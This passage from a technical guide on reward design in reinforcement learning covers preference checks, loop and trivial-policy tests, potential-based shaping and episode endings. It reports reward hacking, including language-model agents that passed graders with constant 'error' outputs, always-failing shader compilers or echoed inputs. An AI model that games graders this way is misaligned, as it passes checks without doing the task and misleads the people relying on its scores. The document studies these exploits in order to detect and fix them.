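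The fraction is the number of completed routes for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half-route driven before the crash. The intersection route is only about 20 metres long, so this reward accepts one collision every 0.11 km. The other reward that passed, from a system called LeTS-Drive, accepts one every 1.02 km. (The appendix misprints LeTS-Drive's return for a crash, but recalculating it from the reward formula gives the same 1.02 km.)

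For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash more per kilometre than any other age group, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, LeTS-Drive's, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that and still be acceptable.

These figures are rough, partly because Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds. One of the seven rewards that favoured the crash came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Police reports also leave out minor collisions, which makes human drivers look safer. But the correction for those collisions would have to be enormous to close a 2,000-fold gap, and most of the seven reversals are too large for a different speed or route length to undo.

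One argument against the test is that a heavy penalty for crashing can teach an agent not to move. A robot that moves at random in the corridor falls six times out of seven. With a fall penalty of 1,084, its average return is about −928, compared with −1 for waiting. The robot would learn to wait, and so would get no practice at delivering.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think a lenient reward is the answer. The heaviest penalty an agent can learn under depends on how well it currently performs, so a penalty that suits a beginner will be too light once the agent has improved. In the corridor, moving at random has a higher return than waiting only if the fall penalty is below about 2.8, so even the original penalty of 5 is too heavy for a beginner. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Alternatively, the designer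 can fix the true penalty at the outset and train with a smaller one that rises to the true value as the agent improves. In the corridor, the penalty could start at 2 and end at 1,084. Knox and colleagues leave it to later work to show that agents can learn to drive this way.

### Outcomes that the reward omits or counts twice

The same sums can show what a reward leaves out. The designer writes two trajectories that differ only in something that matters and checks whether their returns differ. Suppose the robot sets the parcel down gently at the dock in one trajectory and drops it there in the other. Both return 9.94, so the reward doesn't account for broken parcels. The state is just the number of a square, so the designer has to add the parcel's condition to the state before adding a penalty for breaking it.

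Knox and colleagues call such an omission a missing attribute. They listed eight attributes that a driving reward might need:

- progress to the destination
- time spent driving
- collisions
- obeying the law
- fuel consumption
- wear on the vehicle
- the passengers' experience
- effects on the world outside the car

All ten rewards lacked at least one attribute. A reward that leaves out the passengers' experience, for example, gives the agent no reason to avoid violent acceleration. Knox and colleagues say the count is subjective, because one attribute can partly stand in for another. A penalty on acceleration covers some of what passengers dislike, but not braking that is safe yet late enough to frighten them.

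A redundant attribute is the opposite fault, where two parts of the reward measure the same outcome. If a designer penalises both collisions and repair costs, damage to the car from a crash counts twice. Deleting either penalty would leave a gap, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects and damage to the car, then dropping the last part because the repair penalty already includes it.

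An attribute can also be present but measure the wrong thing. Suppose progress is rewarded by the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always drops its passenger exactly halfway then averages 0.5, as does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels, and so would most people. Only a comparison between policies reveals this fault, because the measure ranks individual trips sensibly.

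Even with the right attributes, the designer has to weigh them against each other when they are measured in different units. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money. Governments already do this for the risk of death, using the value of a statistical life, which scales up what people will pay to avoid a small risk. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. A designer who derives a collision penalty from such a figure gives others a justification they can examine.

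These tests are among eight checks in the same paper. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a flaw, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Reward for behaviour that should lead to good outcomes, with no guarantee that it is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| 2. Preference order | A pair of trajectories that the return ranks differently from people | 7 of 9 favoured the crash |
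| 3. Risk tolerance | An indifference point that accepts too much risk | All 9 too lenient |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in the trained agent that raises its return | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but doesn't affect the return | All 10 lacked at least one |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two parts of the reward that measure the same outcome | No count |
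| 7. Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward made to improve a particular agent's results | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | A missing reward formula, discount factor, ending rule or step length | 9 of 10 |

### Measuring agreement over many trajectories

With 12 trajectories there are 66 pairs, and a designer comparing two drafts of a reward may want a single score for each. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed one, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, and the coefficient measures how closely the ranking by return agrees:

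$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *Q* is the number they put in opposite orders. *X*₀ is the number of pairs tied only by return, and *Y*₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete reversal.

For the corridor at *c* = 0.1, two of the three pairs agree and one is reversed, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. At *c* = 0.01, it is 1. With the clipped reward, waiting and falling tie, so the coefficient is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

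The set can include gambles as well as single trajectories. In Muslimani and colleagues' driving example, arriving returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and crashing returns −50. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, but most people would prefer to stay parked. The returns and the human ranking agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

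This score counts every pair equally. A reward that favours a fatal crash over staying parked is penalised no more than a reward that swaps two nearly identical drives. A designer still has to look at the individual reversals, because a reward with a high score can still contain a reversal serious enough to rule it out.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners in Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld that Booth and colleagues used. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between two rewards in each of four rounds. When they saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time. This rose to 93 percent when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95 percent when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. On a scale from 1 to 7, their rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 with only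 the rewards to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the coefficient and plot. They also tended to finish sooner, but the differences in time weren't statistically significant, and the times didn't include the work of ranking the trajectories.

The study's conditions favoured the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues derived the expert's ranking from the task's own score, the number of steps without hunger, and used the same score to judge which reward was better. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes. Participants also chose between finished rewards, which is easier than writing one.

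In the follow-up study *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to touch down between two flags. Participants saw 15 pairs of video clips, and one of the researchers had already chosen the better landing in each pair. After every change to the weights, all participants saw the return of both clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

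Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the other five participants (p = 0.042). The people without the coefficient had everything they needed to find reversals by hand, so the result suggests that a list of returns is hard to use when eight weights interact. But the groups were tiny, and the published average and standard error for the group of five are what we would see if one participant had a perfect reward and the other four had useless ones. One more success in that group would have narrowed the gap considerably.

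The coefficient didn't save much labour either. Participants who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. The 2026 paper therefore also introduces a smooth version of the coefficient, which lets an optimiser set the weights. Anyone using it needs to hold back some ranked pairs for testing, because a reward fitted to a set of pairs will score well on them even if it misranks others.

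The calculation takes little enough computation to run on rewards that nobody has read. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many candidate rewards for a racing game, where training a full-strength agent takes about ten days on a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles and a graphics processor. Their system computed the coefficient for each candidate and trained agents only on the highest-scoring ones. The preferences came from comparisons of agents the system had already trained, so it had none to use in the first round. Another model made those comparisons from video and data of the agents' driving, so a high coefficient meant agreement with that model's judgement.

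### Distances between reward functions

Another group of methods compares two reward functions directly, without ranked trajectories. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the best known of these, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Two reward functions can give different numbers and still have the same best policies, for example if one is double the other or if they differ only by certain kinds of shaping. EPIC removes these differences before it compares the rewards.

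It first puts each reward into a standard form. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), which uses EPIC in a training method, writes this step as

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, and averaging over them cancels any harmless shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over many transitions and defines the distance as √(1 − ρ)/√2, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

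In experiments with learned rewards, a smaller distance to the true reward predicted a higher return for the resulting policies, even in environments not used for learning. But the distance's guarantee is limited. *STARC* (2023) proved that no distance of EPIC's type is "sound", so a small distance doesn't ensure a small loss relative to the range of returns. It also proposed a replacement. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adapts the approach to data that covers only a few of the possible transitions.

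All these distances need a second reward to compare with. A researcher testing a method for learning rewards has one, because the experiment starts from a known true reward. Someone designing a reward for a new task has no true reward to compare a draft with. The designer can still use a distance to measure how far a revision has moved from an earlier version that worked, but they need preferences over trajectories to check whether the first version was right.

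### Trajectories that nobody wrote

A designer checking the CoastRunners score might have written down a clean win, a slow finish and a boat that never leaves the start. The score could rank all three correctly, and the check would still miss the boat circling in the lagoon, because nobody thought to write that trajectory. Comparing returns on a list of trajectories doesn't test how the score ranks behaviour outside the list. Muslimani and colleagues warn that using trajectories from one part of the environment can hide misalignment elsewhere.

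One remedy is to collect trajectories from agents partly trained on several different rewards, because these agents behave in ways a person might not imagine. A person still has to rank the trajectories, but in Hungry Thirsty a set of 12 gave coefficients that closely tracked those from a set of 1,200. This is encouraging, but Hungry Thirsty is a 4 × 4 grid, and the result may not hold in a larger environment, where a small sample could easily miss a rare loophole.

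Knox and colleagues describe a test for use after someone has seen an agent behave badly. The designer edits the recorded trajectory as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, then computes the return of both versions. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. For the boat, the designer would compare another lap of the lagoon with leaving it to finish the race. The comparison can distinguish a faulty reward from an agent that hasn't finished learning, but it requires a trained agent that has already found the loophole.

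Trajectories written by hand also reflect the designer's beliefs about the environment. The designer of the warehouse robot, unaware of the wall, would write a trip down the aisle and compute a high return for it. Replaying the written actions in the simulator exposes this kind of error, since the robot stops at the wall and the return differs from the one computed by hand. If the simulator is also missing the wall, the two returns will agree and the replay won't reveal the error.

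## Finding reward that can be earned without doing the task

A designer can't list every trajectory, but some kinds of unwanted trajectory are common enough to search for directly before training anything. In one kind, the agent goes round in a loop and collects reward on every lap, as the boat in CoastRunners did. In another, the agent earns reward with almost no skill, for example by doing nothing or giving the same answer every time.

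### The loop check

A loop is a series of steps that returns the environment to an earlier state. If the rewards along the loop add up to more than zero, the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating it until the episode ends.

Suppose the corridor's designer keeps the step penalty of 0.01 and adds +1 for each entry to square 1, to get the robot moving in the right direction. Stepping into square 1 and back takes two steps and gains 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. The robot can fit 50 of these laps into 100 steps, for a return of 49, while delivery returns 10.94. A robot that could count its steps could earn 57 by looping for 94 steps and then walking to the dock. It would deliver every parcel, so a designer who looked only at the delivery rate would not notice the looping.

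1. List every reward that the agent can collect more than once in an episode.
2. For each one, find the shortest way to collect it again. Include standing still, which is a loop of one step.
3. Add up all the rewards and penalties around that loop.
4. If the total is positive, multiply it by the number of laps that fit into an episode and compare the result with the return for doing the task.

In a small environment with no randomness, a program can search for loops that give the agent a net gain in reward each time it repeats them. The program reverses the sign of every reward and runs the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes that also detects any loop with a negative total.

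The loop has to restore the whole state, not just the agent's position, as it did in CoastRunners, where the targets reappeared. Giving a bonus only once removes the gain from repeating its loop. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, points out that a one-time bonus can still change which trajectories the reward favours. With a one-time bonus of 6 for entering square 1, a robot that collects it, turns round and falls down the stairs gets a return of 0.97, compared with −1 for a robot that waits at the start.

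According to the same paper, bonuses given at every step can favour delaying the end of the task. If the corridor robot gets 0.2 for each step that ends in square 5, right beside the dock, it can stand there until the cut-off and earn a return of 18.2, compared with 10.14 for delivering the parcel.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe the classic case of a rewarded loop in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their account of the first experiments, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the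 goal and lost no reward on the rest.

### Shaping that cancels around a loop

An obvious repair is to charge the bicycle for riding away as much as it earns for riding towards the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

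$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, this works like paying a walker for every metre climbed and charging for every metre descended. Over a whole trajectory, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_{N-1})] = \Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The added rewards sum to zero around any loop, because it starts and ends in the same state. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) give this as the condition for safe shaping without discounting. A negative sum could also do harm, because it would penalise the agent in tasks that require it to retrace its steps.

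With discounting, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a trajectory of *N* steps with return *G* has the shaped return

$$G_\Phi = G + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't affect the last term, because it doesn't choose where it starts. It can affect the middle term by choosing where and when the episode ends. In Grześ's example, one ending gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

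Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero at every ending, whether it belongs to the task or comes from a step limit. Any shared value would work without discounting, since it would add the same amount to every return, but with discounting a value other than zero would favour ending early or late. If a program learns the potential from data, the designer has to set the zeros explicitly, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

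In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the distance to the dock, so it is −6 at the start. If there is no discounting and the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, each trajectory gains 0 − (−6) = 6. A robot that delivers earns this as +1 on each of six steps. A robot that waits gets all of it at the cut-off, and a robot that falls gets it on the stairs.

| Trajectory | No shaping | +1 per entry to square 1 | Potential, zero at endings | Potential, endings left as distances |
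|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the dock | 9.94 | 10.94 | 15.94 | 15.94 |
| Wait until the cut-off | −1 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Step into the stairwell | −5.01 | −5.01 | 0.99 | −6.01 |
| Step in and out of square 1 | −1 | 49 | 5 | −1 |

The last column also has the outcomes in the right order, but an agent following it would accept more risk. The indifference point between waiting and attempting delivery is 27 percent both without shaping and with shaping that has zeros at the endings, but it drops to 23 percent if the designer forgets the zeros.

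Klassen's slides give a short proof that the method is safe. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action stays the best. It also lowers the value of any policy in that state by Φ(*s*), so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, unless the designer assumes more about the environment or its rewards.

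In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, the agent could repeatedly collect a share of a state's value by standing still. A potential-based scheme gives reward only for changes in potential. Klassen notes that the value function would be an ideal potential, and that a designer can look for a good potential by estimating the value function.

### What shaping can do to training

The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how quickly the agent finds it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that for Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(*s*) to the agent's initial estimates for each state, so a poorly chosen Φ can start the agent with bad estimates.

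The table's third column contains an example. Stepping into the stairwell raises the potential from −6 to 0, so the fall earns 6 − 5 − 0.01 = 0.99, the same as the robot's first step towards the dock. The step towards the dock leads to more reward, but a new robot hasn't learned that yet. Adding 6 to the potential of every square that isn't an ending fixes the problem. The fall then earns −5.01, and the step towards the dock still earns 0.99.

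Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, study constant shifts of this kind and show how much the starting estimates matter. On a 25 × 25 grid, they used the true value function as the potential, which is supposed to give the best possible guidance. An agent whose estimates all started at 0 learned quickly, but agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

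Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode also has a drawback. When the only reward is at the goal, every attempt that misses the goal gets the same return, however close it came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore doesn't set the final potential to zero, which gives up the guarantee but speeds up learning. Anyone who does this needs to compare returns again with the shaping included.

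### Shaping in the driving papers

Thirteen of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed used shaping, rewarding habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or staying in the same lane. These habits usually help, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In one paper, the researchers reported that their cars took worse lines because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

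Knox and colleagues examined 8 of the 13 papers closely. None of the 8 explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee that the shaping was safe, and only two acknowledged using shaping at all, so Knox and colleagues had to use some judgement to decide what counted as shaping. When the two are mixed, a reader can't check whether the shaping cancels out, or tell whether a car crashes because it hasn't finished learning or because crashing earns more reward. Writing the shaping and the true reward as separate functions and recording both returns solves this with almost no extra work.

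Separating them also makes the designer decide what the progress reward is for. Under the CARLA reward, nearly all the return from an episode that ended in a crash came from progress, which the car kept after crashing. If the progress reward were potential-based shaping, with the potential set to zero at every ending, it would add the same total to the return whether the car crashed, parked or arrived. The designer would then need a separate reward for arriving because, as Müller and Kudenko note, potential-based shaping can't create an incentive to reach the goal.

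### Scoring policies that need no skill

The trivial-policy check requires less analysis. The designer writes and runs a few policies that can't do the task: one that does nothing, one that acts at random, and one that always gives the same answer. If any of them scores close to a competent policy, or above what a beginner would get from an honest attempt, the designer should re-examine the reward.

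With *c* = 0.01 and no shaping, a robot that moves left or right at random in the corridor averages a return of about −2.9, which is less than waiting and far less than delivering. Adding the +1 bonus for entering square 1 raises this average only to about −1.5, because the robot usually falls down the stairs before completing many laps. Testing only trivial policies would therefore miss the loop, so a designer needs both checks.

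The trivial-policy check is particularly useful for language-model agents, whose reward often comes from a program or model that grades their work. A grader that counts passed test cases can give a high reward for a constant answer if most cases have the same correct answer. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) call this fault a constant-answer floor. They found it while training a language model in 147 environments and fixed it in 16.

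In one task, agents had to write a graphics driver, which among other things compiles small programs called shaders. In 93 percent of the shader-compilation tests that the agents could see, the correct result was a compilation failure. A driver that always failed to compile shaders therefore passed most of these tests, and this accounted for about 80 percent of each of the top three scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. Always failing thus contributed at least 0.57 to each score, while the best driver that didn't exploit the tests scored 0.37 in total.

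In another task, agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. An interpreter that printed "error" for every program scored 28.74, or 75 percent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Repeated identical scores in training records are a useful warning sign. The designer could have found this score beforehand by submitting a one-line program that always prints "error".

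The set of trivial policies should include random answers as well as constant ones. One grader for cryptography code multiplied the share of valid inputs that a program accepted by the share of invalid inputs that it rejected. A constant answer gets 1 × 0 = 0, but a coin flip gets ½ × ½, a quarter of the available credit. In a simulation, a coin-flipping program would have scored about 12,200, compared with 1,500 for a partial but genuine implementation.

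In one chemistry task, agents had to propose the starting materials for a given product, and the grader measured how similar their proposal was to the true materials. Submitting the product itself scored 0.67, because a product shares most of its structure with its starting materials. Genuine attempts that were wrong averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. Repeating the input therefore also belongs on the list of trivial policies.

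### Correcting for chance

One of Zarov and colleagues' repairs uses Youden's *J*, a measure from medical testing. For a task in which every case calls for either acceptance or rejection, it is

$$J = \frac{\text{correct acceptances}}{\text{cases to accept}} + \frac{\text{correct rejections}}{\text{cases to reject}} - 1$$

A program that ignores its input and rejects a fraction *q* of cases at random gets 1 − *q* on the first term and *q* on the second, so its expected *J* is zero for any *q*, compared with 1 for a perfect program.

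Suppose 93 of 100 shaders should fail to compile and the other 7 should succeed. Suppose also that an honest driver gets 80 of the 93 and 5 of the 7 right.

| Driver | Right on the 93 | Right on the 7 | Share correct | Product of the two rates | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 93 | 0 | 93% | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin (average) | 46.5 | 3.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Honest but imperfect | 80 | 5 | 85% | 0.61 | 0.57 |

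If the reward is the number of correct answers, the driver that always fails scores higher than the honest one. Multiplying the rates corrects this but still rewards the coin-flipper. Using *J* as the reward gives both trivial drivers zero.

Guessers score a *J* of zero only on average. With 7 shaders in the smaller group, a coin-flipper's score typically differs from zero by about 0.2, so the designer should add more shaders that ought to compile. *J* also corrects only for guessing, so a driver that accepts every short shader and rejects every long one could score well if length happened to predict the right answer.

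For the many tasks with more than two possible scores, a designer can rescale the score so that the best trivial policy gets zero. Zarov and colleagues found regression tasks where the zero point was set so low that a model that always predicted the average scored highly. They also added permanent tests that submit empty, constant and always-failing answers and require each to score about zero. These tests keep working when someone later changes the grader.

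### When a loop or a high trivial score is harmless

Sometimes repeating a loop is the intended task. *Circle*, one of Safety-Gymnasium's test environments, rewards an agent for moving quickly around a circle. A robot that patrols a building should also earn reward on every round.

A loop that earns reward can also be harmless if the agent loses more by delaying a later reward. With γ = 0.9, one lap in and out of square 1 earns about 0.98 but postpones delivery by two steps, which reduces the return by about 1.30, so the robot does best by going straight to the dock. With γ = 0.99, the delay reduces the return by only about 0.21, and looping gives the higher return. If a designer leaves such a loop in place, a later change to the discount factor could make the robot exploit it.

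Discounting can also make safe shaping look like a fault. If γ = 0.9 and the potential is minus the distance to the dock, a robot that waits at the start, 6 squares away, earns 0.9 × (−6) + 6 = 0.6 in shaping at every step. If the dock were more than 9 squares away, a step backwards would also earn positive shaping. The loop check would flag both waiting and stepping backwards, but the shaping still adds 6 to the discounted return of every trajectory from the start. A designer should therefore run the loop check on the reward without potential-based shaping, and check separately that the shaping has the right form and that the potential is zero at every ending.

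A high score for a trivial policy does no harm if every policy gets the same bonus. Potential-based shaping raised the return for waiting in the corridor from −1 to 5, but it also raised the return for delivery by 6. The gap between the trivial policy and the others matters more than the trivial policy's own score, and the comparison should include policies that are still learning the task. In the WebAssembly task, the best genuine interpreter scored higher than the constant answer, yet nearly a quarter of sessions ended on the constant answer, perhaps because a half-finished interpreter scored lower.

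Doing nothing can also be the right behaviour. A fire alarm that stays silent through a year without fires deserves full marks. Its designer needs to include some fires in the test so that an alarm that never sounds will fail.

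## How episode endings and discounting change what is learned

The loop check adds up reward until the episode ends, but the value assigned to what follows also matters. Most algorithms set that value to zero by treating the ending as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero.

Whether zero is attractive depends on the other rewards. If ordinary steps cost something, an ending stops the losses, and if they pay something, it stops the income. In the corridor, suppose the dock still gives +10 and the stairwell −5, and the designer changes only the reward for each step:

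| Reward for every step | Walk to the dock | Wait 100 steps | Step into the stairwell | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −14 | −400 | −9 | Stairwell |
| −0.01 | 9.94 | −1 | −5.01 | Dock |
| +0.2 | 11.2 | 20 | −4.8 | Waiting |

Adding the same amount to every step's reward can change what an agent learns, even though it treats all actions alike. According to Knox, it changes nothing only if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. Tasks with a fixed number of steps and tasks that never end meet this condition, but tasks that stop early on success or failure generally don't.

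### Agents that seek or avoid their own end

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. AIXI's model of the world can give the possible next observations *e* probabilities that add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of dying:

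$$L = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid \text{history, action})$$

An observation the agent never receives adds nothing to its expected return. Dying therefore has the same value as entering a permanent state with a reward of zero, even though the designer never specified that reward.

If no reward is negative, an agent that already knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided another action leads to some reward. If all rewards are negative, staying alive is always worth less than zero, the value of death, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from rewards that ranged from 0 to 1 is enough to change the agent's behavior from the first kind to the second. A designer can prevent this by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward, which then shifts along with the others.

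These theorems cover cases where death is certain and all rewards have the same sign. When the signs are mixed, as in the corridor, the designer has to calculate the returns. Martin and colleagues also tentatively suggest that negative rewards could be a safeguard, because a sufficiently capable agent would then shut itself down. They concede that an agent built to destroy itself would also be a safety risk.

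They also show that AIXI, which lives only once, becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk, because it can never observe its own death. The corridor robot doesn't have this problem, since the simulator restarts after every fall.

### Surviving and stopping in imitation learning

The hidden zero also affects agents that learn by copying an expert. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. If *D* is the classifier's probability that a step is the expert's, two common reward formulas are −log(1 − *D*), which is never negative, and log *D*, which is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov et al., 2018) showed that the first formula biases an agent towards surviving and the second towards ending the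 episode, whatever the expert did.

Their example has two ordinary states and a goal that ends the episode. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A dawdling agent reaches the second state, goes back to the first, and then follows the expert's route to the goal.

The move from the first state to the second makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the dawdler's, so *D* is ½ and the reward is 0.30 (using base-10 logarithms). The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the dawdler's, so *D* is ⅔ and the reward is 0.48. The step back earns nothing, because the expert never takes it. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

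- Expert: 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 = 0.77
- Dawdler: 0.30 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.48 = 1.06

The dawdling agent therefore receives more reward for imitating the expert than the expert would. With these rewards, the expert's route has the higher return only if the discount factor is below about 0.73. A perfect classifier wouldn't solve the problem either. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers one that gives a fixed reward for the expert's action and none for any other. In the three-state example, dawdling would still have the higher return at any discount factor above 0.62.

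With the negative formula, every step has a negative reward, so the agent can get a higher total by ending the episode early, even by falling over. A related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses a reward that can be positive or negative. Early in training, however, the agent is clumsy and the classifier easily distinguishes its steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

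They also measured how much an agent can learn from an ending rule without imitation. They used no expert data and fixed the classifier's output at 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. The task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward and the episode ends if it falls. The agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

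Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by letting the classifier set the reward for the absorbing state too. They add that state, marked as absorbing, to both the expert's and the agent's records. If the expert finishes on purpose, reaching the absorbing state looks like expert behaviour and earns reward. On two robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations, an agent using the positive formula without this fix failed completely, while one with it soon learned to imitate the demonstrators. However, *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the fix turns a task of limited length into an endless one and requires extra code around each environment.

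The documentation for imitation, a software library for these methods, argues that the remedy doesn't go far enough. Someone designed the ending rule by hand, so the rule reveals what the task is. In two popular test tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, an algorithm only has to learn whether rewards are positive or negative. Correcting the bias only lets every algorithm exploit that clue equally. The library therefore recommends episodes of fixed length and by default raises an error if they vary. This is a good rule for comparing algorithms, but when someone is training a robot that can fall down the stairs, the ending is part of the task and the designer has to value it correctly.

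### When a cut-off counts as an ending

The value after an episode ends should be zero if the task itself has ended, but not if the simulator stopped while the task could have continued.

Suppose a robot earns +1 for every step it stays balanced, and γ = 0.99. If it can balance indefinitely, its value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Temporal-difference learning moves each prediction towards a target, which depends on whether the task has ended:

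$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task has ended} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a cut-off} \end{cases}$$

For a step that reaches the simulator's limit, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the code records the cut-off as an ending, the target is 1, and the agent learns to expect no further reward after that step.

The robot can't observe how many steps have passed, so that last step looks like all the others and the learning rule averages their targets. With a limit of 100 steps, one target in 100 is wrong, and the prediction settles where *V* = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99*V*, which is about 50, half the correct value of 100. Even a limit of 1,000 steps lowers it to 91.

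The error can change which actions the agent chooses, unless it reduces every prediction equally. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a small gridworld. Reaching one goal gives a reward of 50, and reaching another gives 20. Each move subtracts 1, and staying put subtracts nothing. Episodes start from random squares, and the simulator stops each one after three steps.

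An agent that treats the cut-off as an ending learns that the future disappears after about a third of its steps. For squares that aren't next to a goal, its predictions follow

$$V(s) = -1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.99 \times V(s')$$

A square beside the larger goal has a value of 49, but the value falls to 31 one square further away, then to 20, 12, 7 and 4. On a square six moves from the larger goal and two from the smaller one, heading for the larger goal would seem to be worth about 4, and heading for the smaller one about 12. Without the error, the values would be about 42 and 18. The agent that Pardo and colleagues trained always headed for the closest goal, even when it had too few steps left to get there.

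### Two remedies, for two kinds of time limit

If the time limit belongs to the task, Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the agent's observations. Their gridworld agent then went to the closest goal when it had time to reach it and otherwise stayed put. If the limit exists only for training, they use the predicted value of the last state to estimate the rewards that would have followed, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping. With this method, the agent headed for the goal with a reward of 50.

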